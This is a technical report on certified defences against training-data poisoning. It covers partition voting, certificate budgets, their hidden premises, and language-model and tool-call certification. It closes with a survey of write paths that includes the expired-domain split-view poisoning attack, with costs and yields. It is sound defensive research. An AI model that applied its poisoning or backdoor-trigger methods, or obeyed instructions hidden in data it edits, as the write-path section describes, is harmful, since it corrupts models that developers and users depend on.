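# From a certified poisoning budget to a security claim about a training-data pipeline

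## What a poisoning certificate proves and what it leaves open

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples in order to change what the trained model does. The attacker doesn't modify the model directly. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the resulting model approves his loan. Suppose the lender is a bank that buys repayment records from brokers, and the applicant has a friend at one of them. The friend adds records of a few invented borrowers who resemble the applicant and who all repaid on time. The applicant's own application is ordinary, so the bank finds nothing wrong when it checks it.

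*Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) divides defences into empirical and certified ones. Empirical defences rely on patterns observed in known attacks. A typical one removes outliers from the training data. These defences carry no guarantee, and an attacker who knows the defence can often adapt to it. Certified defences come with a proof that holds under a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker can do.

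A poisoning certificate proves that a single output of a model would have been the same if the training set had differed by up to a certain number of changes. Each change inserts or deletes one training example, so replacing an example counts as two. The certified budget, k, is the largest number of changes the proof covers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) instead defines a certificate as a provable lower bound on the number of samples an attacker needs to change the prediction. In terms of k, that bound is k + 1.

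A poisoning certificate guarantees that the output stays the same, but that output can still be wrong. The definition in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) applies to a prediction whether or not it is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative" therefore has a certificate of any size.

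The proof of k has to come from the structure of the training procedure, because there are too many possible altered sets to retrain on each one. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives the number of training runs this would take. Checking every way of removing up to two examples from a toy set of 13 takes 92 runs, and checking every way of removing up to ten from a set of 1,000 takes around 10²³. These figures cover only deletions, and an attacker who inserts examples can write anything in them.

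### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), introduced by Levine and Feizi (2020), is the simplest structure that limits how far the influence of any one example can spread.

The procedure starts by splitting the training set into m disjoint partitions. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a partition. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by m. Almost any function works if its value depends only on the example, not on the other examples, their number or their order. If the position in the file decided the partition, inserting one record at the top would move every later record into the next partition and change all m partitions.

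The developer then trains a separate model on each partition, using only that partition's data. Training must be deterministic, so that the same partition always yields the same model; Levine and Feizi sorted the examples before training and fixed the random seeds. For each input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the output. Ties go to the class with the smaller number in a fixed numbering.

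Inserting or deleting one example changes exactly one partition. The other m − 1 partitions produce the same models and votes, so at most one vote changes. As Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) note in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, this can shrink the winner's margin by at most two, because the winner may lose a vote to a rival. Several changes in the same partition still change at most one vote. So r changes shrink the margin by at most 2r, and the winner still wins if the margin is large enough to withstand that.

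Write $n_a$ for the votes of the winning output $a$ and $n_b$ for those of another output $b$. Let $t_b$ be 1 if $b$ would win a tie against $a$, and 0 if it would lose one. Then

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{b \neq a}\,(n_b + t_b)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

In the bank example, there are 25 partition models and three possible outputs, numbered 0 for "refuse", 1 for "refer to a clerk" and 2 for "approve". For our applicant, 15 models vote to approve, 7 to refuse and 3 to refer, so approval wins. Refusal has a smaller number than approval and would win a tie between them, so it counts as 7 + 1 = 8, and k is (15 − 8)/2 = 3.5, rounded down to 3. Three changes can bring the vote to 12 against 10, and approval still wins. A fourth can bring it to 11 against 11, and refusal wins the tie. If "approve" had the smallest number, it would win that tie and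 k would be 4.

The argument assumes that changing a single example is enough to switch any partition model's vote to whichever output the attacker prefers. Hammoudeh calls this the unit-cost assumption and notes that it can make DPA underestimate a prediction's robustness, because one record has a limited effect on most models. For attacks that alter only labels, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace the assumption with a calculation of how many flipped labels each partition model can withstand. In some settings, they certify more with 10 partitions than the older method does with 1,000. Plain DPA keeps the assumption, so the number of changed examples needed to alter a prediction may be well above k, though it is always at least k + 1.

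### Which way the guarantee runs

The clean set is the training data as it would have been without the attacker, which is also how Wang and Feizi (2023) define it in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. The collected set is the data the developer actually used. Levine and Feizi's proof starts from the clean set and covers every poisoned set within k changes of it. That suits a benchmark, where the experimenter has the clean set, but the bank has only the collected set that the brokers sent.

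The number of changes between two sets is the same in both directions, so the proof also works starting from the collected set. The bank computes k on that set. Every training set within k changes of it gives the same output, so if the clean set is among them, it would have given the same output too. Drews and colleagues frame their question this way, asking about the sets that an adversary could have attacked to produce the one in hand. In one of their examples, somebody suspects that an attacker contributed ten training points but doesn't know which ten. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also stress that partition-and-vote certificates do not assume a clean training set.

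For the loan, k = 3 means the model would have approved the applicant anyway, provided the attack amounts to three changes or fewer.

Suppose the broker's friend inserted four invented borrowers. On the clean set, the vote was 11 to refuse, 11 to approve and 3 to refer, and the tie rule produced a refusal. Each invented borrower landed in a different partition and turned a refusing model into an approving one, so the vote on the collected set is 15 to approve, 7 to refuse and 3 to refer, as above. The certificate is valid with k = 3, but the attacker still gets the loan.

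The attacker could even have made the certificate look stronger. With 25 well-placed insertions, one per partition, he might change every model's vote. The bank would then see all 25 models in favour and a k of 12, the highest that 25 partitions allow. A large k is therefore not evidence that the data are clean. The theorem does rule out an attacker who alters the output with r changes to the data and leaves a k of r or more. Anyone who relies on the certificate needs information about r from another source.

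### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They reported the median, which is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Training images | Partitions | Median certified budget | Accuracy without attack |
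|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |

At the time, these were the first certificates against insertions and deletions of arbitrary examples. They cover about 0.85% of the training set for MNIST, 0.05% for the traffic signs and 0.02% for CIFAR-10. Since k can never exceed half the number of partitions, a large budget needs many partitions, which leaves each model with little training data. The shares differ because this reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, each of the 3,000 models saw about 20 digits and was right only half the time, yet together they got 93% right. Accuracy suffers more on photographs. When Levine and Feizi went from 50 to 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, the median budget fell from 9 to 5. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble classified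 fewer than half of the images correctly, so there was no median to report.

The budget also applies to each test image separately. Different images may require different poisoned data, so a median of 509 does not mean that a single set of 510 changes would overturn the predictions for half of the test images.

Later work has mostly refined this design. Wang and colleagues let the training subsets overlap in a controlled way, which raised the certified fractions by up to 4.77%. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition-based methods as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker have applied the approach to language models, where they certify some of an agent's tool calls against an adversary who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. The budgets have grown and the certificates cover more kinds of output, but the guarantee is still conditional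 in the same way.

### Two premises, one of them proved

Somebody who cites a certified budget as a reason to trust a model is making an inference, usually without writing it down. Written down, it runs:

1. The output stays the same under any k or fewer changes to the training data.
2. The attacker can make at most k changes.
3. Therefore the attacker cannot change the output.

The inference is valid, but the mathematics supplies only its first line. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) describes the same division in terms of program verification. The precondition is the adversary's power to alter the training set, and the postcondition is the property that holds after training. A certificate proves that the postcondition follows from the precondition, but it gives no evidence that the precondition holds. In the bank's case, k came from a vote count, while the friend's ability to insert borrowers depends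 on how the broker delivers its records and who checks them. If the bank retrained with twice as many partitions, it could get a different k, but the friend could still insert the same number of borrowers.

The second premise also needs justification, because poisoning in bulk may be easy. Wang and Feizi observe that many practical scenarios have no explicit bound on the number of poisoned samples. An attacker can always post more if a developer scrapes the web, or pose as many users if users contribute the data.

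Because k may be pessimistic, an attacker who goes slightly over it will probably fail in many cases. But nobody has proved how much slack there is for a given output (a proof would be a certificate with a larger k), so a defender who relies on that slack no longer has the kind of claim the certificate was supposed to support. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness as a potential security risk in their own right. They discuss certificates against inputs that an attacker alters when the model is already in use, but the worry seems to carry over to training data without much adjustment. Without the second premise, k is still useful as a lower bound, since changing this output takes at least k + 1 changes, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can make that many.

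Settling what a poisoning certificate leaves open takes people as well as proofs, so this report uses four terms to describe who is responsible for what. A claim is the statement that others are asked to rely on, such as "no single broker could have turned this applicant's refusal into an approval". A premise is a statement that must be true for the claim to hold. Evidence is whatever lets someone check a premise without taking another person's word for it. An owner is the named party that must keep a premise true, hold the evidence for it and report when the premise fails.

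The evidence for the bank's first premise is the 25 votes, the hash, the training code and the collected set, from which anyone can recompute the certified value of 3. The modelling team is the natural owner of this evidence. The second premise needs a different kind of evidence, perhaps a limit on how many records each broker may supply and logs showing that the limit held. The modelling team can't produce that, so it must come from whoever runs data intake. If the intake department later raises a broker's limit from three records to three hundred, the certified value for this loan will still be 3 and every vote will still be correct, but the bank's claim will no longer be supported.

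## Reading the certificate: which changes, which training run, which outputs

Two certificates with the same k can cover quite different attacks. Before the bank compares its k of 3 with what the broker's friend can do, it needs answers to five questions about the certificate:

1. Which changes to the training data does it cover, and how does it count them?
2. Which training procedure does the proof assume?
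3. Does the guarantee hold with certainty or only with some probability?
4. Which outputs does it cover?
5. What can an attacker do that lies outside it altogether?

Plain DPA certifies one output at a time against insertions and deletions. The certificate holds with certainty, provided that training is deterministic and a hash assigns the partitions. Other methods give up one of these properties to gain another.

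### Which changes, and how they count

An edited record has to count as two changes because it can affect two votes. Suppose the broker's friend edits a record in partition 4, and the hash sends the edited version to partition 19. The models for both partitions now train on different data, so both votes may change. With k = 3, the certificate covers one edited record plus one invented borrower. Two edited records can change four votes, which is enough to produce an 11–11 tie, and refusal wins ties. In general, a budget of k covers k/2 replacements, rounded down.

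Flipped labels can be an exception. The hash in Levine and Feizi's image tests ignores the label, so an image stays in its partition when an attacker flips its label. Each flip then changes at most one vote, and the same margin withstands k flips instead of k/2.

Some certificates count a replacement as one unit and don't cover insertions. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) assumes an attacker who replaces training examples but never inserts or deletes any. A budget of ten such replacements is not equivalent to k = 20, because the certificate doesn't cover even one insertion. It would be of little use to a bank worried about invented borrowers, at least while brokers can send as many records as they like.

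In return, Rose and Oprea can account for how much the attacker alters each example. They set separate limits on how many training examples he replaces, how far he moves the features of each one, how far he moves its label, and how far he alters the input when the model is in use. An attacker who can only add faint noise to a few photographs is weaker than one who can swap in any photograph he likes, and a proof that uses this difference can cover more photographs.

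*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker alter any fraction of the training set, but limits the size of the change to each example's features and does not allow label changes. This limit can't be converted into a limit on the number of poisoned examples, k. If somebody adds faint noise to all 50,000 photographs in a collection, a certificate with a k of 9 gives no guarantee, while one that limits feature changes may hold. If somebody instead adds nine photographs, the first may hold and the second gives no guarantee.

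### Which training run

A developer who wants equal-sized partitions might shuffle the training set with a fixed random seed and cut it into equal parts. This is deterministic, but a record's partition then depends on how many other records there are, which DPA doesn't allow. Suppose the bank shuffles 1,000 records and splits them into 25 partitions of 40. If the friend inserts one record, the same seed will generally shuffle the 1,001 records into an entirely different order. About 24 in 25 of the old records then land in a new partition, and all 25 models train on different data. A single insertion could therefore change all 25 votes, so the bank can't use its margin to prove anything about insertions.

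If the friend instead edits a record in place, the list keeps its length and order, so every other record stays where it was and only one vote can change. An equal-sized random split can therefore support a budget of in-place replacements, each counting as one unit, but not a budget of insertions or deletions.

Finite aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the hash and adds a second step. The hash first makes m × d small partitions, where the developer chooses d. A fixed rule then copies each small partition into d of m × d training subsets, and one model trains on each subset. As in DPA, a model sees 1/m of the data on average, and an example reaches 1/m of the models. Finite aggregation improves on DPA by counting the damage from each change more precisely. In DPA, an attacker can aim every change at a partition whose model votes for the winner, so the proof must subtract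 two from the margin for each change. In finite aggregation, one change reaches a fixed group of d models, and the attacker gains nothing from any that already vote for the rival. The proof calculates the most damage that a change in each small partition could do, and assumes that the attacker picks the worst ones. The method requires training d times as many models as DPA.

Other methods certify ordinary training, with a single model and no vote. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. At each training step, the method bounds the update that the current batch could produce, given every change the attacker may make to the batch and every parameter value that earlier changes could have led to,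 and widens the limits to match. At the end, every model the attacker could have produced lies between the limits, and the certificate covers whatever holds for all models in that range.

An arbitrary inserted example could produce an update of any size, so the developer has to clip each example's contribution during training to defend against attackers who can insert such examples. The certificate's limits are always valid, but they may be far too wide, partly because the method picks the most damaging examples separately for each parameter, while the attacker has to use the same few examples for all of them.

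Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove this slack in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the attacker's choices, the entire training run and the final test as one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each example the attacker might alter. If the solver runs to the end, it returns the worst possible attack and a proof that none does more damage.

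The result applies to one random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. Each altered example must also take the same place in the training batches as the example it replaces. The 2024 method depends on the same assumptions about seed and order. If the bank retrains with another seed, it needs a new certificate.

Exact certification also limits the size of the problem. The 2026 tests used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. With more flips, its bound was still valid but not tight. Earlier step-by-step methods certified an accuracy of 0% on all of these small problems, so the extra computation did improve the certificates.

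### Certain or only probable

"Exact" in the title of the 2026 paper means that the bound is tight. DPA's k may be lower than the true limit, but it holds with certainty. Methods that train on random samples or random noise give probabilistic guarantees.

Randomised smoothing takes the average vote of many models, each trained on a randomly disturbed copy of the data. If an attacker's changes barely affect the disturbed copies, they can barely affect the average. In bagging, the simplest version, each model trains on a small random sample. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, an attacker has replaced 50 of them, and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a sample contains a replaced example is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Even if one such example let the attacker dictate a model's vote, the winner could lose, and a rival could gain, at most about 9.5 percentage points,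 so the attacker could not overturn a lead of more than about 19 points.

The proof concerns the average over all possible samples. Nobody can train on all of them, so the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models and accepts a small risk that the estimate is wrong. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and set the risk at 0.1%. If that risk applies to each certificate separately, a bank that certifies 10,000 applications must allow for about ten false certificates. Wang and colleagues object to these methods partly because the errors accumulate as long as the model is in use. They also point out that DPA, the deterministic method, certifies more. On CIFAR-10, it certified over 46% of test images as correct against ten poisoned examples, while the sampling methods stayed below 40%.

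Sampling can be combined with noise. RAB adds random noise to the features of the whole training set, and BagFlip combines bagging with random flips of features and labels. Each came with its own proof for its own kind of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea build such certificates from interchangeable parts, using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The first step bounds the divergence between the disturbed data the models train on and the disturbed data they would get from any other training set within the attacker's limits. The second step checks whether any division of the votes between winner, runner-up and the rest is within this bound and puts the runner-up ahead. If none does, the output is safe.

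For normally distributed noise of strength σ, samples of b examples, and an attacker who moves each replaced example by at most ε, the bound is

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{b} \Pr[s]\;\delta\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where s is the number of replaced examples in a sample. The function δ depends on the divergence. For total variation, a simple one, it is δ(x) = 2Φ(x/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

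With no limit on ε, δ equals 1 for every sample that contains a replaced example, and τ is 9.5%, as in the bagging example. With ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, τ falls to 6.6%, so a lead of about 13 points is enough. With ε = 2, τ rises to 9.1%. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST, where the certificates were much larger than plain bagging's at ε = 1 but hardly better at ε = 2. Assuming a limit on the size of each alteration helps only if the limit is tight. Noise also makes the models less accurate, and noise on the labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

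Taheri and colleagues use probability differently. They train a model many times on poisoned data and learn a boundary, called a barrier certificate, between safe and unsafe training runs. They then bound, at a stated confidence, the probability that a new run violates the conditions the boundary depends on. But an attacker chooses the changes deliberately, so a low probability of violation over sampled runs seems less reassuring than a low probability of misjudging a vote share.

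| Method | What limits the attacker's influence | Changes it covers | Guarantee | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Each example reaches one model | Insertions and deletions | Certain | One output |
| Finite aggregation | Each example reaches a known group of models | Insertions and deletions | Certain | One output |
| Bagging | Few samples contain an altered example | Replacements, in the version above | Probabilistic | One output |
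| Sampling with noise | Noise also blurs the alterations | Replacements of limited size | Probabilistic | One output |
| Parameter limits | All reachable models lie in a known range | Limited edits, or any examples if training clips | Certain but loose, one seed | One output or overall performance |
| Mixed-integer programming | A solver finds the worst attack | In-place replacements or limited edits | Certain and tight, one seed | Errors on a test set |
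| Barrier certificates | A learned boundary separates safe from unsafe training | Small edits to any number of examples | Probabilistic | Accuracy on a test set |

### Which outputs

A certificate about overall accuracy may be of little use to the bank. Suppose it proves that poisoning lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the bank decides 40,000 applications. Poisoning could still cause about 400 more wrong decisions, and the applicant needs only one. A certificate for his own application covers the decision he wants to change, but it doesn't show how many other decisions the same attack could overturn. Collective certificates bound that number by applying a single poisoning budget to a whole batch of inputs.

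Generated text is harder to certify because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an attacker changes the third token, a DPA certificate for the tenth no longer applies, because it holds only when the first nine are unchanged. Ghitu and Wicker have the partition models vote on each token in turn, compute a certificate at every position and keep the smallest. An attack within that smallest certificate leaves the first token unchanged, so the models vote on the second token given the same preceding text, and so on to the end.

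Ghitu and Wicker call this property, that no token changes, stability. It is often stricter than necessary. In one of their examples, a harmless answer recommends cleaning a surface with bleach and water, and a harmful one recommends bleach with ammonia. Whether the answer begins with "You" or "To" doesn't affect safety. They therefore define a second property, validity, which means that the attacker can't make the model produce any output from a set of harmful outputs fixed in advance. The certificate covers only the outputs in that set, so if the set contains "mix bleach with ammonia" but not a paraphrase of it, the attacker may still be able to make the model produce the paraphrase.

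To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the fewest changes an attacker needs to make a chosen output win. The attacker moves votes from the leader to the target, and each moved vote takes one change. Once the leader is level with the runner-up, the attacker has to take votes from both, and later perhaps from three or more outputs, until the target wins. In the bank's vote of 15 to approve, 7 to refuse and 3 to refer, moving six votes from "approve" to "refer" makes it 9, 7 and 9. "Refer" then wins the tie because it is numbered lower than "approve". Turning this approval into a referral therefore takes at least six changes, but turning it into a refusal may take only four.

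Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this calculation seems to contain an error. For the referral, it gives nine, the number of votes the target ends up with, instead of six, the number it has to gain. The two numbers are the same when the target starts with no votes, so a nearly unanimous vote is hardly affected. When the target already has support, the printed formula overstates the radius. Anyone implementing the method should check this first.

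### The tool-calling test

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test concerns agents, language models that can call external programs, or tools. They divided 50,000 examples of tool calls involving 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on each. They counted every valid tool call other than the model's own as harmful.

The median radius was 249, just below the ceiling of 250 that 500 votes allow. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough hardware to run them all in parallel, an answer would also take 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median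 radius to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker describe the result as resistance to an attacker who modifies 0.5% of the data, or 249 of 50,000 examples. They define a radius as the smallest number of changes that could produce the harmful output, so k is one less, or 248. They measure the distance between training sets in insertions and deletions, so a modified example counts twice. A k of 248 therefore covers 248 inserted examples but only 124 modified ones, or about 0.25% of the data. They get 0.5% by counting each modified example once.

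Counting a modified example once would be right if it always stayed in its partition. Ghitu and Wicker don't explain how they assigned examples to partitions, only that there were 500 partitions of 100 examples each. A hash would hardly ever produce partitions of exactly equal size. If they used an equal-sized random split, the certificate covers 248 modified examples but no insertions. If they used a hash, it covers 248 insertions or 124 modifications. Anyone relying on the number would have to check the code to see which method they used.

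A second set of tests shows how much stability and validity can differ. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned three small models on a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, divided into 20 partitions. With a budget of five changes, the answers of one model, OLMo-1B, were certifiably stable for an average of only 1.4 tokens, while the validity certificate against a particular unsafe answer lasted for 19 tokens.

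The models in these tests sampled each token at random, strongly favoring likely ones. A vote is therefore a fixed function of the training data only if the sampling seed is also fixed, so anyone who repeats the method has to fix that seed.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried collective certificates on batches of 100 prompts. With a budget of nine changes, the certified share for the first token of an unsafe answer rose from 26–55%, depending on the model, to 93–99%. But the guarantee is weaker, because a collective certificate gives only the number of prompts that any one attack must leave intact, not which ones, so it doesn't protect any particular answer.

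### What lies outside the certificate

All 500 models in the tool-calling test started from the same pretrained model. A change to the fine-tuning data affects only one of them, but poison in the pretraining data would affect all 500, and the vote doesn't protect against that. A claim based on such a certificate should therefore be about the fine-tuning data rather than the training data in general. The shared pretrained model may also help explain why the vote was so close to unanimous, since each model saw only 100 examples of its own.

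In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as an odd phrase, which the attacker later puts into an input. Ghitu and Wicker list such attacks among the problems their method leaves open, but DPA's theorem applies to any input, with or without a trigger. If the bank computes k for the application exactly as submitted, and the attacker made no more than k changes, the poisoned records did not cause the decision. But a certified share that the bank measured beforehand on ordinary applications does not apply to applications with a trigger. The theorem also does not show that the same application would have had the same result without the trigger.

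Rose and Oprea cover this last case by limiting how much the attacker can alter the input. In the formula for τ, they replace ε√s with √(ε²s + ε_t²), where ε_t is that limit. Even a model whose sample contains no replaced example adds to τ, because the altered input goes to every model. They tested this on a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, where the attacker could make small changes to the images but not to the labels. With 2% of the training examples replaced, they still certified over 45% of test images as correct, while RAB's certificates were trivial beyond 0.5%. A large or conspicuous marker would exceed the limit on input changes.

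Voting may well help against triggers even when it provides no certificate. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject. In the most successful of these attacks, the model mentioned the subject 48.9 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data did. With 20 voting models, the increase was 5.7 points. But 20 votes can't certify protection against poisoning of anything near 10% of the data, so this result is evidence about one attack and doesn't guarantee protection against others.

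### An unchanged output can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues base their warning about "guaranteed" robustness on inputs that an attacker alters at run time. A system has no information about whether someone tampered with an input before it arrived. The certificate measures the distance from the input received to the nearest one with a different output, so a tampered input can have a certificate too. The output may also be wrong, as with the learner that always outputs "negative". Cullen and colleagues conclude that having a certificate is not evidence about whether an attack has taken place.

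The same holds for poisoning certificates. In the tool-calling test, about a third of the calls were wrong, and the radius does not distinguish them from the correct ones, since Ghitu and Wicker computed it whether or not the call was right. In their preference tests, later parts of an answer had larger certificates than earlier ones. They traced this to models falling back on stock refusals, which are less informative and became more common when each model had less data.

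Cullen and colleagues also show that a certificate for one way of measuring changes to an input can shrink, or fail, when the attacker makes another kind of change. A poisoning certificate for replacements fails in the same way against insertions. They also warn that attackers can use certificates as a guide, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. If the bank published k for every application, the broker's friend could see whose decision would take the fewest changes to overturn.

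Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), who defend certification, had already given much of the answer in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They propose two ways to use certificates, again for attacks at run time. When developers evaluate a model, they should count only the test inputs on which it is both correct and certified. When the model is in use, it can abstain if certification fails. Mangal and colleagues also point out that, if an attacker has stayed within the limit, a certified output on the attacker's input is the same as the output the original input would have received. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who is known to stay within the limit. The two groups disagree largely about how often anyone knows that. For poisoning, the limit on the attacker's changes is the second premise.

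The defenders' answer is stronger for poisoning than for altered inputs. An attacker who alters an input may also change its right answer, so Mangal and colleagues have to assume that inputs with different right answers are far enough apart. Poisoning the training data changes neither the loan application nor its right answer. If a model is correct and certified for at least k changes on 80% of test inputs, any attack of up to k changes leaves it correct on at least that 80%. This guarantee requires test labels that the attacker couldn't alter, but no assumption about distances between inputs.

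The bank can also abstain, sending an application to a clerk whenever its k is smaller than the number of changes an attacker might have made. Neither practice shows that a particular approval is right, because the 80% is an average and the bank might have approved a bad applicant without any interference. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "certified" will make people neglect other protections, and a better proof would do little to prevent that.

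## Finding who can change the training data, and how much

The bank's certificate for our applicant covers three changes to the training data. To tell whether that is enough, the bank has to find everyone who could make a change, and the broker's friend may be only one of them. A write path is any route by which a person, organisation or program can alter what enters the training set. An attacker's reach is the most changes they could make through all their write paths combined.

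### Listing the write paths

It helps to start at the training run and work backwards. Suppose the bank's training job reads its records from one folder. Four engineers, a program that removes duplicates, and an AI agent that corrects formatting can all edit that folder. The records come from twelve brokers, each with staff who can add records to a delivery. Some brokers buy from other brokers, so the bank has to trace those records too. If the bank had started by asking which outsiders might want to cheat it, it would have found the friend but probably missed its own engineers.

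For each path, the bank then asks what an attacker must control, for how long, how much that would cost, and how many examples the attacker could then affect. The table gives typical answers for ten kinds of path, roughly in the order data travel from publication to training.

| Write path | What the attacker must control | For how long | Main cost | What limits the yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | A domain, a server or a comment form | Until a crawler or download tool fetches the page | Domain fees, or time spent posting | Pages he can alter, less those that filters remove |
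| Public snapshots | An editing account | From the edit until the snapshot | Accounts and good timing | Edits that survive until the snapshot |
| User contributions | One account or many | Until the developer collects the data | Accounts that look genuine | Number of accounts times contributions per account |
| Labelling suppliers and their workers | A worker's login, or the whole delivery | While the job lasts | A bribe, or a job with the supplier | Items the worker labels, or everything delivered |
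| Dataset hosts | An account that can replace published files | Until the developer downloads them | A stolen password | The whole dataset |
| Download tools | A release of the tool | Until the developer runs it | A stolen password, or a maintainer's trust | Everything the tool fetches |
| Storage | Permission to write | A moment before training | A stolen password | Everything in storage |
| Employees | Their own permissions | A moment before training | A bribe or a grievance | Everything they may edit |
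| Synthetic-data generators | The generating model, its prompts or its source texts | While it generates | Depends on which of these he alters | All text that depends on what he altered |
| Automated agents with write access | Text or instructions that the agent reads | While the agent works | Perhaps only the cost of publishing a page | Everything the agent may edit |

Far more people can post a comment than can edit a developer's storage, but anyone who can edit the storage can alter everything in it. An agent may let people who can only submit text change stored data too. If the bank's formatting agent obeys an instruction hidden in a broker's record, whoever wrote that record can use the agent's permissions. The bank should therefore assume that anyone who can write text the agent reads may be able to alter every record the agent can edit.

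### Buying expired domains

Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can alter the training set, and studies what happens next. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into a large dataset, and how much it would cost.

The first attack Carlini and colleagues describe, split-view poisoning, targets datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million image addresses with a caption for each. The list doesn't include the images, so developers have to download them from the original websites. By then, an address may lead to a different image from the one the maintainers saw when they compiled the list, and the attack exploits this difference.

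The cheapest way to carry out the attack is to buy expired domains. The new owner can put any image at the old addresses. He doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download made while he owns the domain will fetch his images.

To measure how much an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M.

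The next table shows what $1,000 would buy in five of the datasets. The number of images is the share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 | at least 5 |
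| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. But a certificate's budget is a number of changes, not a percentage, and 0.61% of FaceScrub is only about 600 images. New datasets aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, at least 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

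The attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. Even by this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They didn't poison any of these downloads, because they returned an error message to every visitor.

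For a particular developer, the date of the download matters more than these averages. Domains that changed hands in 2022 can't affect files that a developer downloaded from LAION-400M in 2021 and kept, but a developer who downloads the dataset again for every training run is exposed each time.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the images he gains control of by buying domains, since he can't change their captions but can choose domains by them. To make a model label an unrelated photograph as an apple, he looks for domains for sale whose images have "apple" in their captions, and puts the photograph at 1,000 of those images' addresses. Carlini and colleagues did this on their own copy of LAION-400M for ten photographs, each with a different false label. For ten other harmless images, they chose captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, so that a filter for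 sexual content would block the images. The domains for each group of ten cost less than $1,000.

Each of the 20 attacks used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A single model trained on the dataset with all 20 attacks in it gave the false label to 60% of the photographs, and the filter blocked about 90% of the harmless images.

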